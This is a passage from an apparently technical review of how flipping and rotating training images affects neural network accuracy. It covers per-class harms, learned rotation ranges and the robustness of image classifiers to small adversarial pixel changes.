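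*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) contains an extreme case of this flat start. It trains a convolutional network to tell wide ellipses from tall ones, using between 16 and 8,000 synthetic images. The network did well with 2,000 or more. With 400, its accuracy was close to chance, even when two rotated copies of each image were added to the training set. A network designed around the symmetry of the problem reached 97.2% with the same 400 images. The task is a hard one for augmentation, because a rotation of 60 degrees, the largest used, can turn a wide ellipse into a tall one. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect rotated copies to help a network that is still performing near chance.

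### When no number of real images is enough

The fitted curve for unaugmented networks levels off at 86.66%. According to the curve, an unaugmented network needs about 145,000 images to reach 80% and about 630,000 to reach 85%, and it cannot reach 87% with any number of images. The exchange rate is therefore undefined for an augmented network that scores 87%.

Geiping and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with blur, noise and other damage. Without augmentation, accuracy levelled off early as the training set grew, because more clean photographs do little to help a network recognise blurred ones. Training on artificially blurred photographs raised accuracy above that level. TrivialAugment with flips and crops did too, once the training set had more than about 3,000 images.

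Flips, however, made the network worse on the damaged photographs, with an exchange rate of 0.63 for left-right flips and 0.11 for upside-down flips. An augmentation has unlimited value when its copies resemble the test images in a way the original collection does not, and a mirrored photograph is no closer to a blurred one than the original was. Random rotation would presumably have the same unlimited value on a test set of randomly rotated photographs, since a collection of upright photographs contains very few such views.

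A "no exchange" result comes from an extrapolated curve and can be fragile. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which networks already make few errors, four randomly cropped copies of each digit had no equivalent in real data, eight copies were equivalent to 1.17 times the data, and sixteen again had no equivalent. Those jumps probably reflect noise in a nearly flat curve. The CIFAR-10-C result is more convincing because it holds across several kinds of augmentation and almost every number of copies.

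### Galaxies and leaves

Butterworth and Spindler (2026), in *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy*, tested flips and rotations separately on images of galaxies, which have no right way up, unlike the photographs in CINIC-10. They trained Zoobot, a network with 5.3 million weights, to predict volunteers' votes on ten questions about a galaxy's shape, such as how tightly its spiral arms wind. The full training set had about 180,000 labelled images, and they also trained on random subsets of 50%, 25% and 10%, the smallest with about 18,000 images.

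All the networks received randomly cropped greyscale images. One group had no other augmentation, another had left-right and upside-down flips, a third had rotation by any angle, and a fourth had rotation with left-right flips. The differences between these groups therefore come only from flips and rotations.

The networks trained without flips or rotations were almost always the least accurate, usually by the widest margin on the 10% subset of 18,000 images. On the question about spiral winding, they trailed the augmented networks by more than ten percentage points with that subset, but by only a few points with 180,000 images. On some easier questions, the gap closed entirely. The winding question received only 37% as many votes as the opening question about whether a galaxy is smooth, so its labels were scarcer than the number of images suggests.

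Flips did about as well as rotation on most questions. Rotation was better for judging how round a galaxy is, but no augmentation was best overall. Under the linear model, rotation should help more, because the two flips reduce the 64 weights of an 8 by 8 image to 16, while adding the quarter turns in D4 reduces them to 10. Butterworth and Spindler trained only one network for each combination of augmentation and set size, so normal variation between training runs could have hidden a difference of a point or so.

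Training with rotation also took longer. On the 10% subset, training lasted 13 minutes without flips or rotations, 32 minutes with flips and 45 minutes with rotation. Each pass through the images took nearly the same time in all cases, but the augmented networks kept improving for more passes before the software stopped training.

Leaves can also appear at any angle in a photograph. *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid CNN-LSTM network for image-based bean leaf disease classification* (2026) trained small networks on photographs of bean leaves and tested each augmentation separately. A plain convolutional network's accuracy rose from 84.1% without augmentation to 88.7% with flips and 89.2% with rotations. A hybrid network, which adds a stage designed for sequences after the convolutional one, rose from 87.7% to 94.4% with flips and 91.8% with rotations. All these accuracies match whole numbers of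 correct answers out of 195. If the test set had 195 images, the plain network classified nine more correctly with flips than without augmentation, and ten more with rotations, so the difference between the two augmentations was a single image.

Rotation made more difference in *Label-Efficient Point Cloud Segmentation with Active Learning* (2025), where the network labels every point in three-dimensional scans. Rotation alone beat all the other augmentations combined with 2% or 10% of the scans, but using every augmentation together was best with the full set. Software can rotate a scan without filling in missing data at the edges, so rotation may help more there than on flat images.

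Augmentation does not always help when the dataset is small. In *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026), accuracy on test images fell as the researchers added more altered copies to 600 chest X-rays.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Few people with 50 labelled images now train a network from scratch. Most adapt a pretrained model, which has already learned general visual features from a very large collection of images. They often freeze its weights and train only a small added part. One might expect augmentation to add little to a model already trained on so many images.

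In *PhaseCLIP*, Catal, Gumus and Ünlü (2026) tested augmentation on satellite and aerial images with 1 to 32 labels per class. They froze CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs, and trained added modules that made up 1.3% of the total weights. The augmentation combined a random crop, enlarged to full size, with a random left-right flip. It added 3.69 percentage points with one label per class, 2.78 with four, 1.42 with eight and 0.83 with 32, averaged over five datasets and four versions of the method.

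The average hides a large difference between datasets. EuroSAT has ten classes of land use, so one label per class means ten labelled images in all. LSRS has 113 classes, many of them similar. For the main version of the method, subtracting the reported gains from the final accuracies gives these percentages:

| Labels per class | EuroSAT, no augmentation | EuroSAT, crops and flips | LSRS, no augmentation | LSRS, crops and flips |
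|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7 | 80.1 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 79.9 | 85.7 | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 52.1 | 59.3 |
| 8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 63.2 | 68.9 |
| 16 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| 32 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.8 |

These columns also let us estimate how many times more labels are needed to reach the same accuracy without augmentation. On LSRS, four labels per class with augmentation give 59.3% accuracy. Without augmentation, reaching that accuracy would take a little over six labels per class, assuming accuracy rises steadily between four labels and eight. The ratio is therefore about 1.6, and it is between 1.5 and 1.6 for every row from 1 label to 16. On EuroSAT the ratio is about 2 with one label per class and 1.6 with two, but roughly 1 from four labels on, where augmentation no longer has a clear effect. Each accuracy is an average over three random choices of labelled images,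 so a difference of half a point means little.

Pretraining helps a model learn more from its first few labels. CLIP classifies 47.9% of EuroSAT images correctly with no labelled examples, using only the class names, and the first few labels then raise its accuracy steeply. Augmentation can increase that gain. A network trained from scratch on ten images would learn almost nothing from them, so augmentation would help very little.

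Catal and colleagues did not separate the effect of flips from that of crops, and crops helped more than flips in the experiments on CINIC-10. They also used only two of the eight versions of each image that rotations and flips can produce (the group D4), although a satellite picture is just as valid upside down or on its side. Their figures could therefore overstate the flip's contribution and understate the gain possible from all of D4.

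Some indirect evidence suggests that flips are safer than the other alterations in the mixture. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) generates many altered copies of each labelled image and keeps the 15 that a pretrained model places closest to a written description of the class. The discarded copies were mostly random crops that left out the object; colour changes that blurred or blackened the picture were the next most common. However, this measures how well the copies match a description, not how much each kind of copy improves accuracy.

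*ABO-Med* (2026), another recent study with few labels, found that the choice of augmentation matters a good deal. The effect of standard augmentation varied across sets of medical images. Operations chosen to suit each type of image improved average accuracy over the baseline augmentation by 1.69% for cervical smears, 2.72% for skin lesions and 6.01% for breast tissue. Those operations included changes of scale, position and sharpness, so the figures do not isolate the effect of flips or rotations either.

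*LIFT+* (2025) argues for using less augmentation when adapting a large pretrained model. Adaptation may take only 5 to 15 passes through the images, so each image appears in only a few altered versions and a badly distorted one has more influence. This objection applies more to crops and colour changes than to flips, which cannot remove or blur the object. The short schedule also limits how much variety harmless augmentation can add. If training picks one of the eight D4 versions at random on each pass, an image appears in about four different versions on average after 5 passes, and in about seven after 15.

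### How much orientation still matters to a pretrained model

For pathology, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of flips and quarter turns in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*. At test time, they averaged the classifier's predictions over the eight versions of each image, which made the result exactly invariant to them. The gain measures how much accuracy the classifier had been losing by depending on orientation. It differs from the gain from training on the copies, which also regularises the network.

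The study compared nine models pretrained on microscope images of tissue with six pretrained on everyday photographs. It froze each model and trained a linear classifier on top, using one version of each image. The smallest of the four datasets, MHIST, has 2,175 training images of bowel polyps, which the classifier must sort into benign and precancerous. Averaging over the eight versions of each image produced by flips and quarter turns raised the mean accuracy on MHIST from 76.1% to 77.7% for the photograph models, and from 77.3% to 77.4% for the tissue models. Across all four datasets, the mean gains were 1.28 percentage points for the photograph models and 0.30 for the tissue models. Most of the gain came from the flips.

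Rotating an image changed the tissue models' internal features about as much as it changed those of the photograph models, even though the tissue models' pretraining typically included flips and rotations. The tissue models' predictions were steadier because their features separated the classes more widely, so a change of the same size less often moved an image across the boundary between two classes. A good pretrained model can therefore reduce the need for geometric augmentation even if its features are not invariant to the transformations.

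Chen, Foit and colleagues also retrained all the weights of the six photograph models, using random D4 transformations along with crops, blur and colour changes. Mean accuracy over the four datasets rose from 71.5% to 79.9%, though most of the gain may come from the retraining itself. Averaging over the eight versions then added only 0.80 points instead of 1.28, so the models had learned part of the symmetry from the augmented images. On MHIST, however, the benefit of averaging did not shrink. The researchers concluded that 2,175 images were too few to teach the models invariance, even when every image was randomly rotated and flipped.

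## When do rotation and flipping lower accuracy?

Tissue under a microscope has no right way up, so rotating it is safe even when it helps little. Many other images do have a correct orientation, and rotating them can make the label wrong or produce images the network will never have to classify. Rotation can also blur the details that the label depends on. Accuracy can fall for particular classes even when the average rises.

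### Copies with the wrong label

*Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) points out that a 6 rotated too far becomes a 9. Suppose that an upside-down 9 looked exactly like a 6, that the training set had equal numbers of 6s and 9s, and that every digit was rotated at random by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Upright 6s labelled "6" and upside-down 9s labelled "9" would then be equally common, and no network could do better than guess between them.

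The loss of accuracy depends on the augmentation probability and the range of angles. If only half of the digits go through the random turn, a shape that looks like an upright 6 is a real 6 five times out of six, so the network can still classify it correctly, though with less confidence. If the angle varies continuously, no rotated 6 matches a rotated 9 as long as the range is at most 90 degrees either way. With a range of 120 degrees either way, half of the 6s turn by more than 60 degrees, and each of those matches some rotated 9. Upright 6s stay unambiguous until the range reaches 180 degrees either way.

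Mirroring can also make an image's label wrong. *Visual Chirality* (2020), a study of how reflection changes collections of photographs, found that text, watches and the buttoned side of a shirt can all reveal that a picture has been mirrored. Most of these clues don't affect the label, because a mirrored shirt is still a shirt. But mirroring does change the correct label when the task is to tell "b" from "d" or a left hand from a right one. In a chest X-ray, it makes the heart appear on the other side of the body, which is the sign of a rare condition called dextrocardia. If a scan's labels mark the left and right kidneys, the software must swap the two labels when it mirrors the scan.

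In factory inspection, a wrong orientation can itself be a defect. MVTec-AD is a standard set of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, used to test how well a detector finds defects after receiving only normal examples. All its normal transistors have the same orientation, and a misrotated one counts as defective. *SubspaceAD* (2026) describes a test that randomly rotated the normal examples, and calls this counterproductive for such products. With rotation, the detector receives misrotated products as normal examples.

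Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, prove a general version of this. Let f* give the true label of any image, and let f be the trained network. If

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f^*(gx)\rVert^2 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f(gx)\rVert^2 = 0,$$

then f differs from f*. The first condition means that some transformations g change the true label, and the second that the network fits every copy perfectly. A larger network or longer training cannot remove the error, because the error is in the labels.

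### Copies that never occur at test time

A network may gain nothing from learning to recognise an upside-down car, even though it is still a car. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments, upside-down flips made 48,000 photographs about half as valuable for training ConvMixer. Rotating CIFAR-10 photographs by up to 180 degrees also lowers clean accuracy.

The results of Geiping and colleagues only partly fit the usual explanation, which is that the network uses part of its limited capacity to handle the extra orientations. If size were the main limit, upside-down flips should have helped the small ResNet-8 less than ResNet-18, but they helped both by almost the same amount. ConvMixer has fewer built-in assumptions about images, so the network's design may matter more than its number of weights.

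Correctly labelled copies can lower accuracy even when the model has plenty of capacity. Balestriero and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Raghunathan and colleagues on linear models with more weights than examples. Many such models fit the training data exactly, and a common rule is to choose the one with the smallest weights. Adding correctly labelled copies changes which model is chosen, and the new one can have a higher test error. The effect disappears once there are enough examples to determine all the weights.

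One remedy is to finish training on unaltered images. Xu and colleagues improved accuracy on CIFAR images by training on a mixture of altered and original images and then fine-tuning on the originals alone, according to *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024).

### Blur, empty corners and hidden traces

Interpolation can erase the detail that a label depends on. In a row of one-pixel stripes with values 0, 255, 0, 255, sampling halfway between pixels gives 127.5 everywhere, so the stripes vanish. The same sampling makes a one-pixel-wide scratch two pixels wide and half as strong. If the scratch was already faint, the copy may show no defect but is still labelled "scratched". When every training image is rotated by a random angle, the network also hardly ever receives a perfectly sharp picture, although the test pictures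 may all be sharp.

Empty corners take up more of the picture than one might expect. Rotating a square image by an angle φ between 0 and 90 degrees leaves this share of the frame empty:

$$\frac{\sin\varphi + \cos\varphi - 1}{\sin\varphi + \cos\varphi + 1}.$$

Rotating a square image leaves 10% of the frame empty at 15 degrees and 17% at 45 degrees. An equal area of the original picture falls outside the frame, so objects near the edge may disappear. Whatever fills the empty corners can also mislead the network, as when black corners resembled ash in the wildfire images.

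Quarter turns and flips avoid both problems, but they can still leave traces. *Visual Chirality* shows that JPEG compression and demosaicing, in which a camera fills in the colours its sensor did not record, leave faint patterns that mirroring reverses. A network could in principle use these patterns to tell augmented copies from originals and treat the two differently, which would weaken the invariance that augmentation is meant to teach. It is unclear whether this lowers accuracy in ordinary classification.

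### When some classes lose

Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They varied the minimum size of the random crops from the whole picture down to 8% of its area. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. For 4.5% of the classes, a statistical test at 95% confidence rejected the hypothesis that cropping had helped.

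These results concern crops, not rotations. Random left-right flips were used throughout, so the comparison doesn't measure their effect either. Weight decay, a regulariser that penalises large weights, also failed to help 30.3% of classes by the same test, so the effect isn't limited to augmentation. It also varies between networks. Cropping failed to help 1.0% of classes for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional design.

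Balestriero and colleagues suggest that the same crop can keep the label correct for one class but not for another. Some objects remain recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others become harder to identify when half of it is removed. But when the researchers stopped cropping images from the classes that had lost accuracy, those classes still lost just as much.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that overlap between classes is a better explanation. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network starts to classify wheels as cars. Preventing this requires changing the crops of cars; leaving the wheel photographs uncropped does not help.

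They also found that ImageNet's labels make the harm look larger than it is. Each photograph has one official label, though several may be correct, and some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same. On the 50 worst-affected classes, strong cropping lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points under the official labels, but by only 1 point when any plausible label counted as correct. By the second measure, accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest cropping.

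Some of the harm is real, however. Of the confusions in the most affected classes, about 53% were between similar things such as a frying pan and a wok, 21% between things that often appear together, 16% between ambiguous classes and 10% between unrelated things such as a bath towel and a pillow. Kirichenko and colleagues then adjusted the crops for the 50 classes that attracted the most additional wrong answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent by the official labels:

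| Random crops in training | All classes | 50 worst-affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| None for the affected classes, strong for the rest | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Adjusted for the classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

The adjustment recovered almost half of the accuracy that mild cropping would have restored to the affected classes, and it barely lowered average accuracy.

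The same reasoning should apply to rotation. If upside-down 9s look like 6s, exempting the 6s from rotation doesn't fix the problem, and the 9s need a narrower range of rotation. There is less direct evidence for this, because although Kirichenko and colleagues saw similar confusions with RandAugment, that method mixes rotation with many other changes. *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (Angelakis and Rass, 2024) reports that adding random left-right flips contributes to the uneven effect across classes.

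### Choosing by inspection

Practitioners often decide whether to rotate or flip images by looking at how the objects appear in them. Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, used rotation for only two of the 15 MVTec-AD categories, hazelnuts and screws, because only those appear at any angle in the normal training images. For these they added copies at every multiple of 45 degrees, giving eight views of each image. They used no flips.

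Their detector compares small patches of a test image with patches from a few normal examples, and treats a patch with no close match as a possible defect. Patches from a tilted screw therefore match poorly when the only example is upright. *AnomalyDINO* (2024), from which Khan and Krawczyk took the rule, measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a defective item receives a higher defect score than a normal one. With one example screw, adding rotated copies raised AUROC from 65.6% to 89.2%. With enough example screws in different positions, the copies were no longer needed.

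*DuoAD* (2026) selects rotations and flips automatically for each category. Its results with DINOv3, a pretrained image model, allow a check on the manual rule:

| Category | Times rotation selected, out of 5 | Score without augmentation | Score with all augmentations | Score with selected augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screw | 5 | 56.8 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Cable | 5 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Hazelnut | 5 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
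| Capsule | 0 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 92.8 |
| Transistor | 0 | 93.4 | 92.4 | 93.8 |

The automatic method selected rotation for more categories than the manual rule did, but only screws gained much. For transistors it always chose flips and never rotation, and this worked better than using all the augmentations or none. With the older DINOv2 model, selection again scored highest on transistors, at 93.7, but this time using all the augmentations did no harm (92.9, compared with 92.1 for none).

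Another option is to train with several rotation ranges and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which consists of labelled images held back from training. Matymov, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection*, object that this takes many training runs. The comparison is also imprecise with few labels. At 80% accuracy on 50 validation images, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, which is larger than many of the accuracy differences the comparison would have to detect.

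### Learning the range from the training images

Benton and colleagues' method, Augerino, adjusts the range of rotation during training and needs no validation set. It draws a random number ε between −1 and 1 and rotates the image by εr, where r is the current range. A small change in r changes the angle slightly, so the software can calculate how the loss responds and update r along with the weights θ:

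$$\min_{\theta,\,r}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\; L(\theta, R_{\varepsilon r}x, y) - \lambda r^2.$$

Here R rotates the image by the angle in its subscript. The last term rewards a wide range, with a strength set by λ. Without it, minimizing the training loss would not widen the range, since extra rotations never make the training images easier to fit. The reward widens the range while the rotations preserve the label and the loss stays almost flat, and the widening stops once they start to change labels and the loss rises steeply. At test time, Augerino averages the network's predictions over several random rotations from the learned range.

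Benton and colleagues tested Augerino, a method that learns how far to rotate training images, on pictures of two video-game characters, Mario and Iggy. The pictures were tilted by up to 45 degrees from upright or from upside down, and the label gave both the character and which way up it was. A picture already tilted by 45 degrees can turn only 45 degrees further before it reaches the horizontal, and Augerino learned a range close to that. When the task was to predict how far a photograph of a face had been turned, it learned a range of about 0.2 degrees. A network with full rotation invariance built in cannot do either task, because it gives the same answer at every angle.

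Augerino's advantage was less clear on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy was 90.6% without augmentation, 92.6% with a fixed set that included flips and crops, and 93.8% with Augerino averaging over four copies of each image. Augerino reached 92.2% with one copy, so its lead over the fixed set may come more from averaging than from a better choice of augmentation range.

Augerino is also limited in which transformations it can learn. It covers rotations, shifts, stretches and shears, but its formula cannot produce a mirror image. Its single range around zero cannot represent a set such as "upright or upside down, but not sideways". Augerino also uses the same range for every image. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) instead learns a separate range for each class, so it could allow any rotation of a 0 but restrict the rotation of a 6.

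Researchers disagree about whether the reward for wide ranges needs tuning. Benton and colleagues found that its strength hardly mattered. Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, argue that it may need tuning on a validation set, and that the result depends on how the programmer expresses the transformations. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) supports their concern, because its own method found the correct angle for Mario and Iggy but missed it when given Augerino's reward term.

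Immer and colleagues replace the reward with the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all the weights the model might have had. A suitable invariance raises this probability because more of the possible weight settings then fit the labels. This average can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so their method, LILA, estimates it from how well the trained weights fit the labels and the curvature of the loss around those weights. Averaging over S transformed copies of each input multiplies computing time and memory by S.

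On CIFAR-10 images rotated within a limited range, accuracy was 59.9% without learned invariance, 74.8% with Augerino and 77.7% with LILA. On ordinary handwritten digits, however, Augerino lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.3%, while LILA raised it to 99.4%. With 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, Augerino raised accuracy by 18 percentage points and LILA by 22, compared with a network without learned invariance. These gains do not show that learning the range works better than using the usual flips and crops.

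## Does ordinary augmentation make a network easier or harder to fool with small pixel changes?

The usual mix of flips, crops, colour changes and slight rotations makes a network somewhat harder to fool, but only when the pixel changes are much smaller than those in standard tests. The main evidence comes from two sets of experiments that Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues published in 2020 and 2024. Both used 50,000 labelled images, and neither tested flips or rotations on their own. In other experiments, much wider rotations made networks easier to fool.

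### Why accuracy and robustness can move apart

Let m(x) be the gap between a network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. The network classifies the image x correctly as long as this gap is positive. A small pixel change δ alters the gap by about ∇m(x)·δ, so the smallest L2 change that closes it has a size of about

$$\frac{m(x)}{\lVert \nabla m(x) \rVert_2}.$$

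For an L∞ budget, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient instead.

Augmentation can change both the gap and the gradient. Suppose the gap on a test image is 6 and the gradient's norm is 20, so an attacker needs a change of about 0.3. If augmentation raises the gap to 8 but the norm to 40, a change of about 0.2 is enough. The same training might also fix some of the network's errors, raising accuracy even though many images had become easier to attack.

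### The 2020 experiments

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) compared several kinds of augmentation by training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with one kind at a time. Its "classical" augmentation combined left-right flips, random crops, rotations of up to 2 degrees, and changes of up to 25% in brightness, contrast and saturation. The alternatives were Mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels in the same proportions, and artificial photographs from two generative models. The experiments varied the augmentation probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with three networks trained at each setting.

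The attacks on the test images used PGD with L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, for 10 or 100 steps. The main measure is risk under attack, the share of test images the network gets wrong after the attack, or 100% minus robust accuracy.

Classical augmentation gave the lowest error on clean images, 5.39% at a probability of 0.8. Mixup reduced the error less, and the artificial photographs hardly changed it. Although mixup improved accuracy, it raised the risk under all four attacks. Networks trained with classical augmentation or artificial photographs were much harder to fool.

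It is less clear whether more classical augmentation is better, because the answer depended on the attack:

| Attack | Risk as the probability of classical augmentation rises |
|---|---|
| L2, 10 steps | Does not rise |
| L2, 100 steps | Rises |
| L∞, 10 or 100 steps | Falls |

Among the L2 results, the 100-step attack deserves more weight because it searches more thoroughly. The L∞ attacks gave the opposite result, but their budgets were very large for networks without adversarial training. The smallest was 0.03, or about 7.7/255, which permits an L2 change of up to 1.7. With that budget, nearly every image should have some change that fools the network, so the remaining differences between networks may reflect how often PGD failed to find one.

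### The 2024 experiments

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues later trained the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training photographs each. They added three methods to the comparison. Manifold Mixup blends the network's internal features instead of the pictures. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and mixes the labels. Cutout blanks out a square that can cover a quarter of the picture. For CIFAR-10 they also used artificial photographs from a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. They trained networks with each method alone and with classical augmentation added.

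All the attacks used 100 steps of PGD. The main results are for an L2 budget of 0.1 and an L∞ budget of 1/255, which allows each colour value to change by a single step. The researchers chose budgets just large enough to reveal differences between the networks. The table gives their overall assessment, compared with no augmentation:

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Much higher | Much higher |
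| Mixup | Slightly lower | Much lower |
| Manifold Mixup | Much higher | Much lower |
| CutMix | Much higher | Much lower |
| Cutout | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
| Diffusion images | Much lower | About the same |
| Classical and Mixup | Much higher | Slightly higher |
| Classical and Manifold Mixup | Much higher | Slightly higher |
| Classical and CutMix | Much higher | Slightly higher |
| Classical and Cutout | Much higher | Much higher |
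| Classical and diffusion images | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |

Earlier papers credited Mixup, CutMix and similar methods with improving robustness, but always used them together with classical augmentation. The 2024 results suggest that classical augmentation produced the improvement. Mixup and CutMix may even have reduced it, since networks trained with each combination were less robust than those trained with classical augmentation alone.

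Using Mixup and CutMix more often in training did much more damage, while using classical augmentation more often made little difference. The rise in risk seen with 100-step attacks in 2020 therefore did not reappear as a clear trend, although the network and the budgets were different.

### Random changes around an image

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also measured how readily each network changes its mind when nobody is attacking it. They draw n random points y₁ to yₙ at a fixed distance from a test image x and count how many of them the network classifies differently from x:

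$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) \neq f(y_j)\big].$$

The average over all test images is the decision-function roughness. In 2020 it was called prediction-change stress and was calculated using 1,000 random points for each image.

Roughness correlated with the risk under attack. Networks trained with Mixup alone had rough decision functions and were easy to fool, while classical augmentation gave smoother functions. The roughness measurements support the attack results because they don't use gradients, so a network that withstands PGD only by making its gradients vanish would not get a better roughness score.

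However, roughness is a poor estimate of what an attacker can do. The researchers present it as an approximation of the chance that any point within a given distance changes the prediction. On CIFAR-10, at an L2 distance of 0.1, roughness ranged from about 0.3% to 1%, while PGD attacks limited to the same distance fooled the network on roughly 50% to 90% of the images.

The difference comes from the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random change typically moves it in any one direction by only 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, of the change's length. A random change of length 0.1 therefore moves the image about 0.002 towards the nearest boundary between classes, whereas an attacker can move it the full 0.1 in that direction. Roughness mainly measures how many images already lie almost on a boundary.

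### Resemblance to non-robust features

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that some patterns in photographs predict the label well but are meaningless to people, and that small pixel changes can reverse them. A network that relies on these non-robust features can be accurate and still easy to fool. The researchers also published two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one built from the features that an adversarially trained network uses and the other from those that an ordinary network uses.

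Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested whether augmented photographs resemble the non-robust version. They took 10,000 augmented images, 10,000 robust ones and 10,000 non-robust ones. A pretrained network described each image with 124,928 numbers, which the researchers compressed to 100. They then found the nearest neighbour of each augmented image. The table gives the percentage of neighbours that came from each set:

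| Augmentation | Other augmented images | Robust images | Non-robust images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 77.8 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| Cutout | 61.8 | 10.0 | 28.2 |
| Diffusion images | 43.4 | 17.7 | 38.8 |
| Mixup | 27.5 | 19.7 | 52.8 |
| CutMix | 16.2 | 30.1 | 53.7 |
| Classical and Mixup | 85.9 | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Classical and Cutout | 92.1 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Classical and CutMix | 70.1 | 14.2 | 15.7 |

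The table is weak evidence about the cause of the vulnerability. Mixup and CutMix have the largest shares of non-robust neighbours and produced some of the most vulnerable networks, which fits the hypothesis, but CutMix also has the largest share of robust neighbours. Classical augmentation has few neighbours in either set, mostly because its images are close to one another. Adding Mixup to classical augmentation lowered the non-robust share, but the resulting network was less robust. The table also has no row for unaltered photographs, so it is unclear whether classical augmentation moves images away from non-robust features or leaves them where they were.

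### Larger budgets

The benefit of classical augmentation almost disappears at the perturbation budgets researchers normally use. When Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues raised the L2 budget on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.5, PGD fooled the networks on about 98% to 100% of images, whatever the augmentation. An L∞ budget of 4/255 had the same effect. At 8/255, PGD fooled them on more than 99.7% of images, so robust accuracy was below 0.3%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% robust accuracy at that budget, though against a PGD attack with fewer steps.

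Classical augmentation therefore seems to move the boundary between classes slightly further from a typical photograph, but not far enough to stop a realistic attack. The methods were ranked using PGD, without a check by AutoAttack. Augmentation can change how confident a network is, which affects PGD, so some of the differences between methods could come from the attack. The agreement with roughness makes it less likely that the attack explains all of them.

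### Does Mixup help after all?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, report results that seem to favour Mixup and CutMix. They trained a larger network, WRN-34-10, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. These are some of its accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.1 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| RandAugment | 92.6 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| CutMix | 90.6 | 23.4 | 4.9 |
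| Mixup | 90.9 | 21.4 | 6.2 |

Most of the apparent benefit comes from soft labels, which Mixup and CutMix use to divide the probability between several classes. When Wang and colleagues trained with Mixup but without soft labels, accuracy under FGSM was only 3.9%, lower than the baseline. Adding soft labels to RandAugment raised accuracy under the same attack from 6.4% to 43.5%.

That jump is probably not all real robustness. With soft labels, RandAugment kept 43.5% accuracy under single-step FGSM but only 22.1% under PGD, so much of the gain depended on a weak attack. The CIFAR-100 results also give reason for doubt, because the baseline network scored 2.8% under FGSM and 6.0% under PGD, although PGD is the stronger attack. Either PGD had a smaller budget or it often failed. These results do not overturn the finding that Mixup alone makes networks more vulnerable, but they show that the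 choice of attack and labels can easily reverse a ranking.

### Which part of the mixture helps?

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues never tested flips, crops, rotations and colour changes separately, so the improvement could come entirely from the crops or the colour changes. The rotations in the 2020 experiments were also tiny. Turning a 32 by 32 picture by 2 degrees moves its corners by about three-quarters of a pixel and everything else by less, so the main effects are a slight shift and some blur. The 2024 paper does not give its range of angles.

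LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation*, used a narrower mixture of left-right flips and shifts of up to 4 pixels. They did not attack their networks, but measured two properties that affect how an attack works. The norm of the score's gradient measures how steeply the score changes with the pixels, and rugosity measures how much that gradient changes between nearby images. A function with a constant gradient has zero rugosity.

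| Network and test images | Accuracy without and with augmentation | Rugosity without and with | Gradient norm without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 84.9, 91.0 | 0.50, 0.12 | 105.4, 107.8 |
| Plain convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 87.4, 91.7 | 0.10, 0.11 | 102, 138 |
| ResNet, house numbers | 93.9, 94.1 | 0.09, 0.01 | 47.8, 56.5 |
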